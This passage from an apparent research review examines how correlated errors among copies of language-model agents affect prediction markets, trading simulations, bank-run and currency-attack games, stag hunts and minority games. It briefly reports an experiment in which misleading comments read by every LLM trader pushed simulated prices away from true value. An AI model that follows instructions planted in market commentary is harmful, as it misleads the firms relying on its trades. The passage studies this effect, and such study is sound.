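In the baseline, κ is 1/3 when private errors are independent, 0.40 when ρ = 0.5, and 0.50, the Bayesian weight, when ρ = 1. A buyer with a private reading of 98 and a public reading of 104 would bid 102, 101.6 and 101 respectively. Morris and Shin studied a two-player version with correlated errors and found effects similar to those in their main model. But a buyer can adjust in this way only if it knows that its rivals tend to misread their data as it does.

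### How similar the models' mistakes are

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured error correlations for small open models. The models chose between a right and a wrong answer to each question in a test of common misconceptions. In one experiment, each run answered alone, so no agent could copy another. Errors in two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Meta's Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. For runs of different models, the average was 0.40.

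With an error correlation of 0.68, ten copies of a model provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps. In simulated prediction markets with 5 to 40 copies of Llama, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, while a single copy reached 70%.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference training, which trains a model to favor the kinds of answers that evaluators prefer. They compared Tulu 3 models before and after this step. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so its copies made fewer mistakes, but when one made a mistake, the others were more likely to make one too.

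Large commercial models also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Although the models came from three different companies, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The 0.77 overstates how similarly the models misread evidence. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and part of every outcome is chance. Two forecasters who both say 50% before a coin toss make identical errors, however differently they reason. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

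Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on the site after ChatGPT's release, and found none. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

When models fail on the same question, they often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

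None of these figures can simply replace ρ in the copper game. Every model saw the same questions, and a hard or misleading question can make many models fail at once. Copper buyers read different order books, so their errors may be much less alike. The test of common misconceptions probably also produces more shared errors than ordinary business data would.

### When agreement helps a market and when it harms it

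In the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues, the gap between price and true value left a remainder of each model's trades unexplained. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks only the first term, so the second sets a floor on the variance. This second term has the same form as the shared part of the private error above. The floor of 0.010 was about half of a single model's variance, which implies a correlation of about one half.

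The 64 scenarios varied the price gap, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, which removes some of the randomness, so single runs would probably be less correlated. The remainder also includes any response to trends or analysts' views, even a sensible one, so it is not all error.

More capable models had more similar remainders. Capability and shared provider together explained 48% of the variation in similarity between pairs of models on one measure of capability and 58% on another, but sharing a provider made no significant difference.

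Both findings come from 21 pairs of only seven models, so the pairs are not 21 independent observations. The models listed for the experiments include two from each of four companies, so at most three pairs could have shared a provider, which is too few to conclude that a model's provider doesn't matter.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market combined copies of one language model with traders that bought and sold at random. The researchers ran each version five times.

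Prices followed the true value more closely as language-model traders replaced random ones. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's gap was the largest because it traded cautiously, placing the smallest orders in response to a given mispricing. Agreement among traders brings the price to its true value faster only if they agree on the right value.

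The misleading comments described earlier raised that gap to five to seven times its size in a market of random traders, because they led the models to place orders that moved the price away from the true value. When the comments were generic, every order that moved the price moved it toward the true value. With the misleading comments, that share fell to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

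This result has several weaknesses. Ross and colleagues ran each version of this second experiment only three times. Sonnet may have done worst because it followed the comments' instructions most faithfully. Every language-model trader saw the misleading comments. There was no market in which only some traders saw them, or in which the comments erred in different directions, so we can't tell how much of the damage more varied information would have prevented.

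### Reading the same documents

In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Song (2026) varied how many of the documents retrieved by agents were held in common. The agents traded cryptocurrencies on past minute-by-minute prices. They all saw the same market data, followed the same risk limits and could not communicate.

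The average correlation between two agents' actions was 0.04 when they had no documents in common and 0.41 when they had the same documents. With the same documents, the agents' combined positions also became more volatile, and their average profits did not consistently improve.

The agents had the same prices throughout, so the overlap in documents accounts for nearly all of this increase. That is somewhat reassuring for the copper buyers, whose order books differ. But Song measured the correlation of actions, which also depends on random variation in how agents trade. This correlation was only 0.41 even among agents with identical documents, so their errors in reading the evidence could have been more alike than their actions.

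Shared documents also have features of both private and public signals. If thirty of the forty copper buyers retrieve the same report from a supplier and each treats it as its own research, an error in the report affects all thirty bids, as an error in the market summary would. But the buyers would give the report no extra weight as a guide to one another's bids unless they learned that the others had it too.

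### When a misreading spreads

Agents who start with different ways of reading evidence can come to share one by talking. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models a group whose members keep receiving private data while exchanging both their beliefs about which hypothesis is true and their interpretations, meaning what evidence they would expect under each hypothesis. The paper proves that the interpretations converge to a single one, which lies closest to the initial interpretations of the most influential members. The group then settles on whichever hypothesis best fits everyone's data under that interpretation.

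In the main example, two communities judge a vaccine by the share of severe cases that are among vaccinated people. In both places 70% of people are vaccinated, so if the vaccine did nothing, 70% of severe cases would be among vaccinated people. In one version, both communities observe 40%, which means the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease.

The first community expects 30% of severe cases to be in vaccinated people if the vaccine works and 70% if it doesn't, so it correctly concludes that the vaccine works. The second expects 5% if it works and 80% if it doesn't. On those expectations, a severe case is 16 times as likely to be in a vaccinated person if the vaccine fails as if it works, but only about 5 times as likely to be in an unvaccinated person if the vaccine works as if it fails. The second community therefore concludes that the vaccine fails.

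Once the communities talk to each other, both conclude that the vaccine fails if the second has 90% of the influence over interpretations, even if the first has 90% of the influence over beliefs. If the two swap roles, both conclude that it works. The data are genuine in both cases, and the group becomes unanimous and increasingly confident whether it is right or wrong.

Sharing interpretations can therefore help a group or mislead it. If every member already reads its own data correctly, sharing cannot improve the result, and it can make the result worse when members observe different data, because one common interpretation can't fit every member's data.

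The copper buyers' shared bias tends to be larger when one buyer has most of the influence. Suppose each of the 40 buyers has its own rule for turning orders into a price, and each rule has an independent bias with variance v. If the buyers average their rules equally, they all end up with the same bias, but its variance is only v/40. If one buyer's rule gets 90% of the weight, the variance is at least 0.81v, and everyone ends up with nearly that buyer's bias. A widely copied prompt could have the same effect as an influential buyer. Copies of one model may share a bias without exchanging anything, because they start with much the same interpretation.

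Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides assume that interpretations change only through conversation and never in response to data. A buyer that could see its predictions fail every quarter might correct its rule, so their result applies best when feedback is slow or hard to interpret.

### Why capable models can copy less but agree more

In the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, more capable models generally copied popularity counts less, but Ross and colleagues found that such models resembled each other more. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's choices with those its own copies made without seeing any counts. If every copy made the same mistake with and without the counts, this measure would show no herding.

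A model with firm judgments may be less easily swayed by a count. If developers train such models on similar data toward similar goals, the models' judgments may also agree more. In the copper game, that would mean less copying but a higher ρ. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, although three models appear in both papers: GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hashemi and colleagues studied populations of a single model, while Ross and colleagues compared different models.

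A higher correlation does not necessarily make the group's average less accurate, because the floor is ρσ² and more capable models may have smaller errors. If ρ rose from 0.3 to 0.5 while the error variance halved, the floor would fall by a sixth. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability could push ρ and σ² in opposite directions. Their estimate of 0.010 pools all seven models, so it doesn't show whether the floor rises with capability.

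### Mixing models and sources

An operator could try to make the agents' errors less alike by using several models. By Begin and colleagues' formula, ten agents, each on a different model, with a correlation of 0.40 between them, would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model. Five copies each of two models would be worth about 1.8, because many pairs would still share a model.

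Different instructions can help nearly as much. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Varying the randomness of the copies' answers lowered it to 0.45 but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Randomness might be more useful in games that reward being different, which *Crowded at the Frontier* sets out to test.

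Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing them by provider. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used answers to open-ended prompts to estimate how differently models generate text. Pairs that differed more were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. Groups selected for this diversity also converged on one wrong answer less often than equally capable groups. But models from 20 providers showed little such diversity, which limits what selection can achieve.

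Mixing models can also mean including weaker ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was sometimes outvoted. The shared wrong answers account for some of this shortfall, and the weaker models' votes probably do too.

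In the copper market, switching from one model to a mixture may make the average bid more accurate but each individual buyer less accurate. Suppose the switch raises the variance of each buyer's private error from 1 to 1.2 but lowers ρ, the correlation between buyers' errors, from 0.68 to 0.40. The shared part of the variance then falls from 0.68 to 0.48, which improves the average bid, but each employer has a less accurate buyer. Ross and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem, since each firm prefers the most capable model even if the market would do better with more variety.

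Using different models doesn't remove errors that come from shared text. Ross and colleagues divide the remainder in agents' trades into a part shared by copies of one model, a part shared by all agents, and an individual part. In their framework, mixing models reduces the part shared by copies but not the part shared by all agents, which includes the effect of misleading comments that every trader reads. They also assume that different model families have independent habits. Begin and colleagues' correlation of 0.40 between models suggests that this assumption is optimistic, although some of the correlation may come from the questions themselves. To reduce both kinds of shared error, an operator would need varied sources as well as varied models.

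The copper buyers' order books already give them varied sources, so the most useful thing still to measure is how similarly copies of one model misread different documents. An experimenter could generate many order books from one known state and have the agents estimate that state. The experimenter could then compare copies of one model with a mix of models, and different order books with identical ones, to find how much of ρ comes from the model and how much from the text.

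There is even less evidence from live markets. Hashemi and colleagues leave mixed groups of models to future work, and all of Ross and colleagues' evidence comes from simulations. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, measures of herding and correlated positions already exist, but none of the studies it reviews applies them to live trading by agents. To explain why positions were correlated, investigators would also need to know which model each agent used and what it had read, but no single firm has those records for the whole market.

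## Threshold games and games that reward being different

In the matching game, a copper buyer that bids a little too low loses a little money. In a threshold game, by contrast, an action is worthwhile only if enough others take it, as when depositors run on a bank or speculators attack a currency. In other games, agents gain by acting differently from each other, as when trucks choose between two roads. If agents put extra weight on their private signals, a bank run depends less on the shared news, and for trucks trying to avoid a crowded road, that extra weight may be the right strategy.

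### When a run has one equilibrium and when it has several

Suppose a very large number of copper buyers have paid the same smelter in advance. Each can withdraw now and recover half its money. A buyer that waits gets all its money back if the smelter survives and nothing if it fails, so a buyer should withdraw if failure seems more likely than survival. The state θ is now the smelter's financial strength, and the smelter fails if the share of buyers who withdraw exceeds θ. If θ is below 0, the smelter fails even if nobody withdraws, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does.

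If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria. In one, all the buyers withdraw because each expects the others to, and the smelter fails. In the other, they all wait because each expects the others to wait, and it survives.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that private uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium. Morris and Shin applied this approach, called *global games*, to currency attacks in 1998. Suppose each buyer sees only its own noisy reading of θ. A buyer with a reading far below 0 withdraws no matter what it expects the others to do. A buyer with a slightly higher reading knows that many others probably have readings that low, so it withdraws too. This reasoning continues upward, and a similar chain runs downward from very high readings, where waiting is always best. The two chains meet at a single cutoff, with buyers withdrawing below it and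 waiting above it.

A buyer whose reading is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether it is higher or lower than most. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2002) explains that the solution of such a game matches the choice of someone who thinks every share of attackers is equally likely. For the smelter, that puts the cutoff at a strength of 0.5.

A public signal can bring back several equilibria, because it helps each buyer guess what the others will do. To see when, suppose that errors are normally distributed and that buyers withdraw if their private reading is below x\*. Let θ\* be the strength at which the smelter only just fails. The share who withdraw at that strength must equal θ\* itself:

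θ\* = Φ(√β(x\* − θ\*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A buyer whose reading is exactly x\* must consider failure and survival equally likely, so its best estimate of the state must also equal θ\*:

(αy + βx\*) / (α + β) = θ\*

Solving the last equation for x\* and substituting it into the one before gives

Φ⁻¹(θ\*) = (α/√β)(θ\* − y)

Both sides rise with θ\*. The left side is a curve whose slope is never less than √(2π), about 2.51, and the right side is a straight line with slope α/√β. If the line is no steeper than the flattest part of the curve, they cross only once. If it is steeper, some values of y make them cross three times. There is therefore one equilibrium for every possible public signal only if

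α/√β ≤ √(2π)

Changing how much buyers recover when they withdraw adds a constant to the right side and leaves this condition unchanged.

The condition is hard to meet when the public signal is precise. If the market summary's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the private errors must have a standard deviation of about 0.025 or less.

In the matching game only the ratio of the two precisions mattered, but here their size matters too. If both signals have a standard deviation of 0.5, there is one equilibrium, but if both standard deviations fall to 0.1, there can be several. With a summary of 0.5, the smelter might then fail at almost any strength below 1 or survive at almost any strength above 0, depending on what buyers expect. Improving both signals equally can therefore make self-fulfilling runs possible again.

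### What extra private weight does to a run

Suppose both signals have a standard deviation of 0.5, so there is one equilibrium. With a summary of 0.5, buyers withdraw if their own reading is below 0.5, and the smelter fails if its strength is below 0.5. The table shows what happens if the summary is slightly worse, at 0.4. The last column gives the chance that the smelter fails, as judged by someone who has seen only the summary.

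| How buyers behave | Withdraw if own reading is below | Smelter fails if strength is below | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1.14 | 0.77 | 77% |
| Overrate their own data, otherwise reason fully | 0.98 | 0.71 | 73% |
| Weigh the signals correctly but expect half the others to withdraw | 0.60 | 0.54 | 61% |

In equilibrium, a small piece of bad news has a large effect. Each buyer lowers its estimate of the smelter's strength and also expects more withdrawals, because the others have read the same summary. The buyers in the middle row put a weight of 0.55 on their own data, as in the earlier illustration of Wang and Liu's results, and expect the others to do the same. This weighting lowers each buyer's cutoff, but it reduces the chance of failure by only four percentage points. The reduction is sixteen points when buyers ignore how others will react to the summary.

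The effect reverses if the summary is good. With a summary of 0.6, the chances of failure are 23%, 27% and 39%. Extra private weight therefore makes a joint run less likely after bad news and more likely after good news. Cornand (2004), in *Speculative Attack and Informational Structure*, reports a related result by the economist Christina Metz. More precise public information and less precise private information both make an attack more likely when fundamentals are bad and less likely when fundamentals are good.

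Giving extra weight to their own data also does little to prevent multiple equilibria among buyers. If they treat that data as 1.2 times as precise as it is, the public signal precision at which a second equilibrium appears rises by only about 11%.

### How people play threshold games

Heinemann and colleagues tested this theory on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in 25 sessions of 15 people. Participants chose between a sure payment of 20 or 50 points and a risky option, which represented joining an attack on a currency. The attack paid Y points if enough people joined and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and fewer people had to join when Y was higher. In most sessions, an attack needed ten people when Y was 40 and five when it was 60.

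In 13 sessions, everyone saw the exact value of Y. In the other 12, each person saw only a private hint within 10 points of it. In theory, with a sure payment of 20, groups in the public sessions could start attacking at any value of Y from 20 to 76.

Cornand later ran 12 sessions of the same game in Lyon, each with 15 people, and gave each person two hints. In six sessions one hint was private and the other public, and in the other six both were public. All hints were within 10 points of Y. The table gives the average value of Y at which attacks began to succeed. A lower value means successful attacks were more common.

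| Sure payment | Theory, private hint | Private hint | Y announced | One private and one public hint | Two public hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 36.4 |
| 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.9 |

Announcing Y did not make attacks erratic. In 24 of 26 stages of the public sessions, a single value of Y separated all the failed attacks from all the successful ones, compared with 9 of 24 stages with private hints. The difference is partly because private hints are random, so an attack near the cutoff can succeed or fail by luck even if everyone's strategy is known. Public information lowered the cutoff by about 2.5 points, making a successful attack about three percentage points more likely. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that a game having several equilibria in theory is a poor reason to expect instability in practice.

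In nine of twelve stages, participants in Lyon who had one public and one private hint tended to give the public one more weight, although the two were equally accurate. Cornand reports p-values of 0.019 and 0.073. The chance of nine or more heads in twelve coin tosses is 0.073, and the same people played both stages of each session, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Attacks were less common with one public hint than with two, and the range of Y in which they succeeded only some of the time was about half as wide. Cornand's explanation is that people treated a single public hint as a focal point but, when there were two, could not tell which one others would follow. An operator that publishes two market summaries might create the same confusion.

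Groups in both experiments also attacked more readily for a given sure payment if they had started with the payment of 50. In Lyon, the starting payment affected the cutoff more than the type of information did.

### Language models in a run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, gave a similar decision to 30 agents running on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. The agents held shares in a fund with 50 investors, and the other 20 never redeemed. An agent that redeemed received 1, and one that stayed received 2θ minus a loss that grew with the number of redemptions, because the fund had to sell assets at a discount. Redeeming was always best when θ was below 0.5, and staying was always best when it was above 0.77. Between those values, each choice was best if all the other agents made it too.

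When the prompt gave the exact value of θ, all the agents redeemed if it was below 0.5 and all stayed if it was above 0.77. Between those values, some redeemed and others stayed. They seem to have understood the payoffs. In a version where the fund could default, they estimated in their written reasoning that the break-even number of redemptions was 13.6 on average when θ was 0.55, close to the correct 13.3. But they formed different beliefs about one another, even though their prompts were identical and the researchers had set the randomness of the answers to its minimum. Some expected everyone to stay because that was best for the group, some expected everyone to play safe, and some treated both choices as equally likely.

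The prompt also didn't state that the other agents knew θ, so θ wasn't common knowledge. This may have added to the disagreement.

The split largely disappeared when each agent instead received a private reading of θ, with an error of up to 0.01 or 0.05. The prompt explained that the others had independent readings. Total redemptions followed the theory closely across values of θ. With the numbers Anand and colleagues used, the theory predicts that agents redeem if their readings are below a cutoff of 0.57. In the round they analyzed in detail, θ was 0.55 and the error was up to 0.05. All 30 agents reasoned that the others would redeem below some cutoff, and 16 redeemed, compared with the 21 or 22 that the theoretical cutoff implies on average.

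Private signals therefore made these agents' behavior more uniform, as the global-games argument implies. But the argument is well known, and some agents explicitly identified the game as a global game in their reasoning. Agents that encounter a run through news articles and account balances may not recognize it as one. The experiment also never gave an agent both a private and a public signal, so it cannot show how language models would weigh the two in a run.

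### Learning algorithms in runs and currency attacks

Anand and colleagues compared the language models with *Q-learning* algorithms. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what each action has earned in each situation and chooses the action with the higher estimate more and more often. It doesn't read prompts or reason about other agents, so its behavior is weak evidence about language models.

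When given the exact value of θ, the Q-learners all switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.56, roughly the best threshold for a player if the others choose at random. The researchers then let the fund default with probability 1 − θ, without changing the average payoff from staying. The language models behaved much as before, but the Q-learners kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, well above the point where staying is always best. A default lowers a Q-learner's estimate of the payoff from staying. Once that estimate falls below the sure payment from redeeming, the algorithm rarely stays again, so it has little chance to correct the estimate.

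In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) had pairs of Q-learners play a currency attack game, with 1,000 simulated sessions per setting. Attacking cost 18 and paid θ if the attack succeeded. When θ was between 0 and 100, an attack succeeded only if both learners attacked. When θ stayed fixed during training, the pairs learned to attack if it was above 36, the value at which an attacker whose partner attacks half the time breaks even.

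In other sessions θ changed every round, and the learners saw noisy signals of it. The learned cutoff varied more from session to session with a public signal than with a private one, the opposite of what Heinemann and colleagues found in people. The public signal also raised the cutoff when the noise was large, which made attacks rarer, and lowered it slightly when the noise was small. These patterns may depend on the settings used, since some of Yang's other results reversed when the algorithms learned faster.

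When the Q-learners saw a private and a public signal of equal accuracy, they reacted more strongly to the public one. Morris and Shin's agents do the same, but Q-learners have no beliefs about what others believe. They probably favored the public signal because it influenced both learners at once during training, so attacks after a high public signal succeeded more often. A shared feed could therefore gain extra influence over trained agents even if none of them reasons about who else reads it.

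Yang's Q-learners that saw only a public random number unrelated to θ learned to attack regardless of its value. Yang also concludes from this that Q-learners are misled by shared noise, but that seems to be a misreading, because these agents were ignoring the number. Always attacking was a sensible choice for agents with no useful information, since θ averaged 50 and an attack cost 18.

### Stag hunts with unreliable reports

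The public information in a threshold game can also be a record of what others have done. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of language-model agents play a stag hunt in turn, with each agent seeing the choices reported before its own. Each group used one of seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In the main setting, the hunt succeeded if at least three of five agents hunted stag. Each stag hunter earned 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while an agent that hunted hare always earned 2.

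The researchers reversed the choices of some agents, and no agent knew that this could happen. The reversed choices appeared in the public record and counted toward the result.

The hunt succeeded 97% of the time when the software reversed the choice of one agent in five, but only 12% of the time when it reversed four in five. Most of this drop was mechanical, because if all five agents choose stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter remains. Under the agents' original choices, 78% of hunts would still have succeeded.

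Still, the agents responded to the false record. An agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the earlier reports were "stag" than if none were. When three or four agents' choices were reversed, the public record also predicted the other agents' choices better than the hidden original choices did. A misleading feed could therefore weaken cooperation, but the experiment cannot show by how much, because groups of five never played with accurate reports. The agents were also told to help the group reach the best equilibrium, which may have kept them choosing stag after discouraging reports.

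### The right private weight when being different pays

Now suppose the copper buyers send trucks along the same road. Each decides how many to send, based on its own drivers' reports and a traffic forecast that everyone reads. The right number depends on the road's unknown capacity, but a buyer should send fewer if it expects the others to send many, which makes this a game of strategic substitutes.

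Morris and Shin's formulas extend to this case if −p replaces r, where p measures the gain from differing. The best action becomes

action = (1 + p) × (its estimate of the state) − p × (its estimate of the others' average action)

and matching coefficients as before gives the equilibrium private weight:

κ = β(1 + p) / (α + β(1 + p))

Each buyer now has a reason to put less weight on the forecast, because it expects the others to follow the forecast. Suppose a buyer would estimate 98 trucks from its own reports and 104 from the forecast, and the two are equally precise. Its best estimate is 101. With p = 0.5, it expects the others to send 102.2 on average, so it sends 100.4, which corresponds to a private weight of 0.6.

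| Gain from differing p | κ, equally precise signals | κ, public signal three times as precise | κ, private signal three times as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.86 |

If the signals are equally precise, the private weight of 0.55 that left the buyers under-coordinated in some versions of the matching game would be about right here for p = 0.2. For p = 0.5, it would be too small, and the buyers would follow the forecast too closely. The full range for Wang and Liu's main models, 0.51 to 0.58, would be right for values of p from about 0.04 to 0.38, but too high if the forecast were much more accurate than the drivers' reports.

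Agents can also gain by reading different things. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* gives an example of two employers that screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each employer's AI agent can read either the résumés or the cover letters, which are equally informative. The share of people hired who are highly productive rises from 69% when both agents read the same documents to 73% when they read different ones, because the employers no longer make the same mistakes.

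### Whether language models can act differently from their copies

The weight agents put on private information matters less when they must choose one of two roads and have no private information about either. If copies of a model receive the same prompt and always answer it the same way, they will all take the same road. To spread out, they have to randomize or find some other difference between them.

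*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* tested this with 16 language models and 301 people. They answered 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a color. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others were offered a reward, either for matching another player or for answering differently. The people could earn real money, but the models were only told they would receive a reward. The table shows how often two copies of one model, or two people, gave the same answer.

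| Task | Copies of one model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the other player | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from the other player | 27% | 4% |

The models changed their answers in the right direction in both cases, which is some evidence that language models respond to a coordination motive. They were much better than people at matching but much worse at differing. In their written reasoning, they often identified the right strategy, such as picking something obscure, but copies of a model tended to pick the same obscure thing.

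Models varied widely. When two copies of the same model had to give different answers, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. Pairing different models, giving them different personas and making their answers more random all reduced agreement, as did asking a model to list many valid answers and then pick one at random. These percentages don't carry over directly to a choice between two roads, where even agents choosing by fair coin flips would agree half the time.

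In a repeated game, agents might learn to spread out. *Crowded at the Frontier* reports a pilot of the minority game with 11 agents, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each round, agents on the less crowded side gained a point and the others lost one. Each agent saw which side had won the last three rounds, along with its own record. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the analysis used the last 50.

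A single Pro agent did slightly better than the Flash-Lite agents, by 0.11 points per round, though this could easily be chance. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents. Six Pro agents (a share of 0.55) did worse than the Flash-Lite agents by 0.33 points per round. Agents that shared the less crowded side as well as possible would have kept an advantage of 0.36. When all 11 agents ran on Pro, each lost 0.40 points per round, compared with about 0.25 if they had all tossed coins.

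Six agents out of eleven are always the majority when they agree, so any shared habit would produce this loss, not just a failed attempt to outguess the weaker model. The pilot ran each combination only one to three times and tested no shares between 0.27 and 0.55, so the share at which the stronger model starts to lose is uncertain.

The researchers also gave every agent a private random number in each round to use as a coin toss. This made the Pro agents' choices less alike in two of the three groups with more than one Pro agent, but did not restore their advantage. The agents mostly ignored the number. Pro's choices matched the obvious rule (side A for numbers below one half) 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which implies that the number decided about a sixth of its choices. The paper's formula for large populations implies that Pro agents with a share of 0.55 would have to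 replace about 86% of their choices with coin tosses to keep any advantage.

An operator could have its software choose at random instead of leaving the choice to the model, but the right probabilities depend on how many rivals use the same model, which the operator may not know. Where agents act in turn, current information about crowding might work better, as the remaining-capacity figures did in Ezaki and colleagues' freight market.
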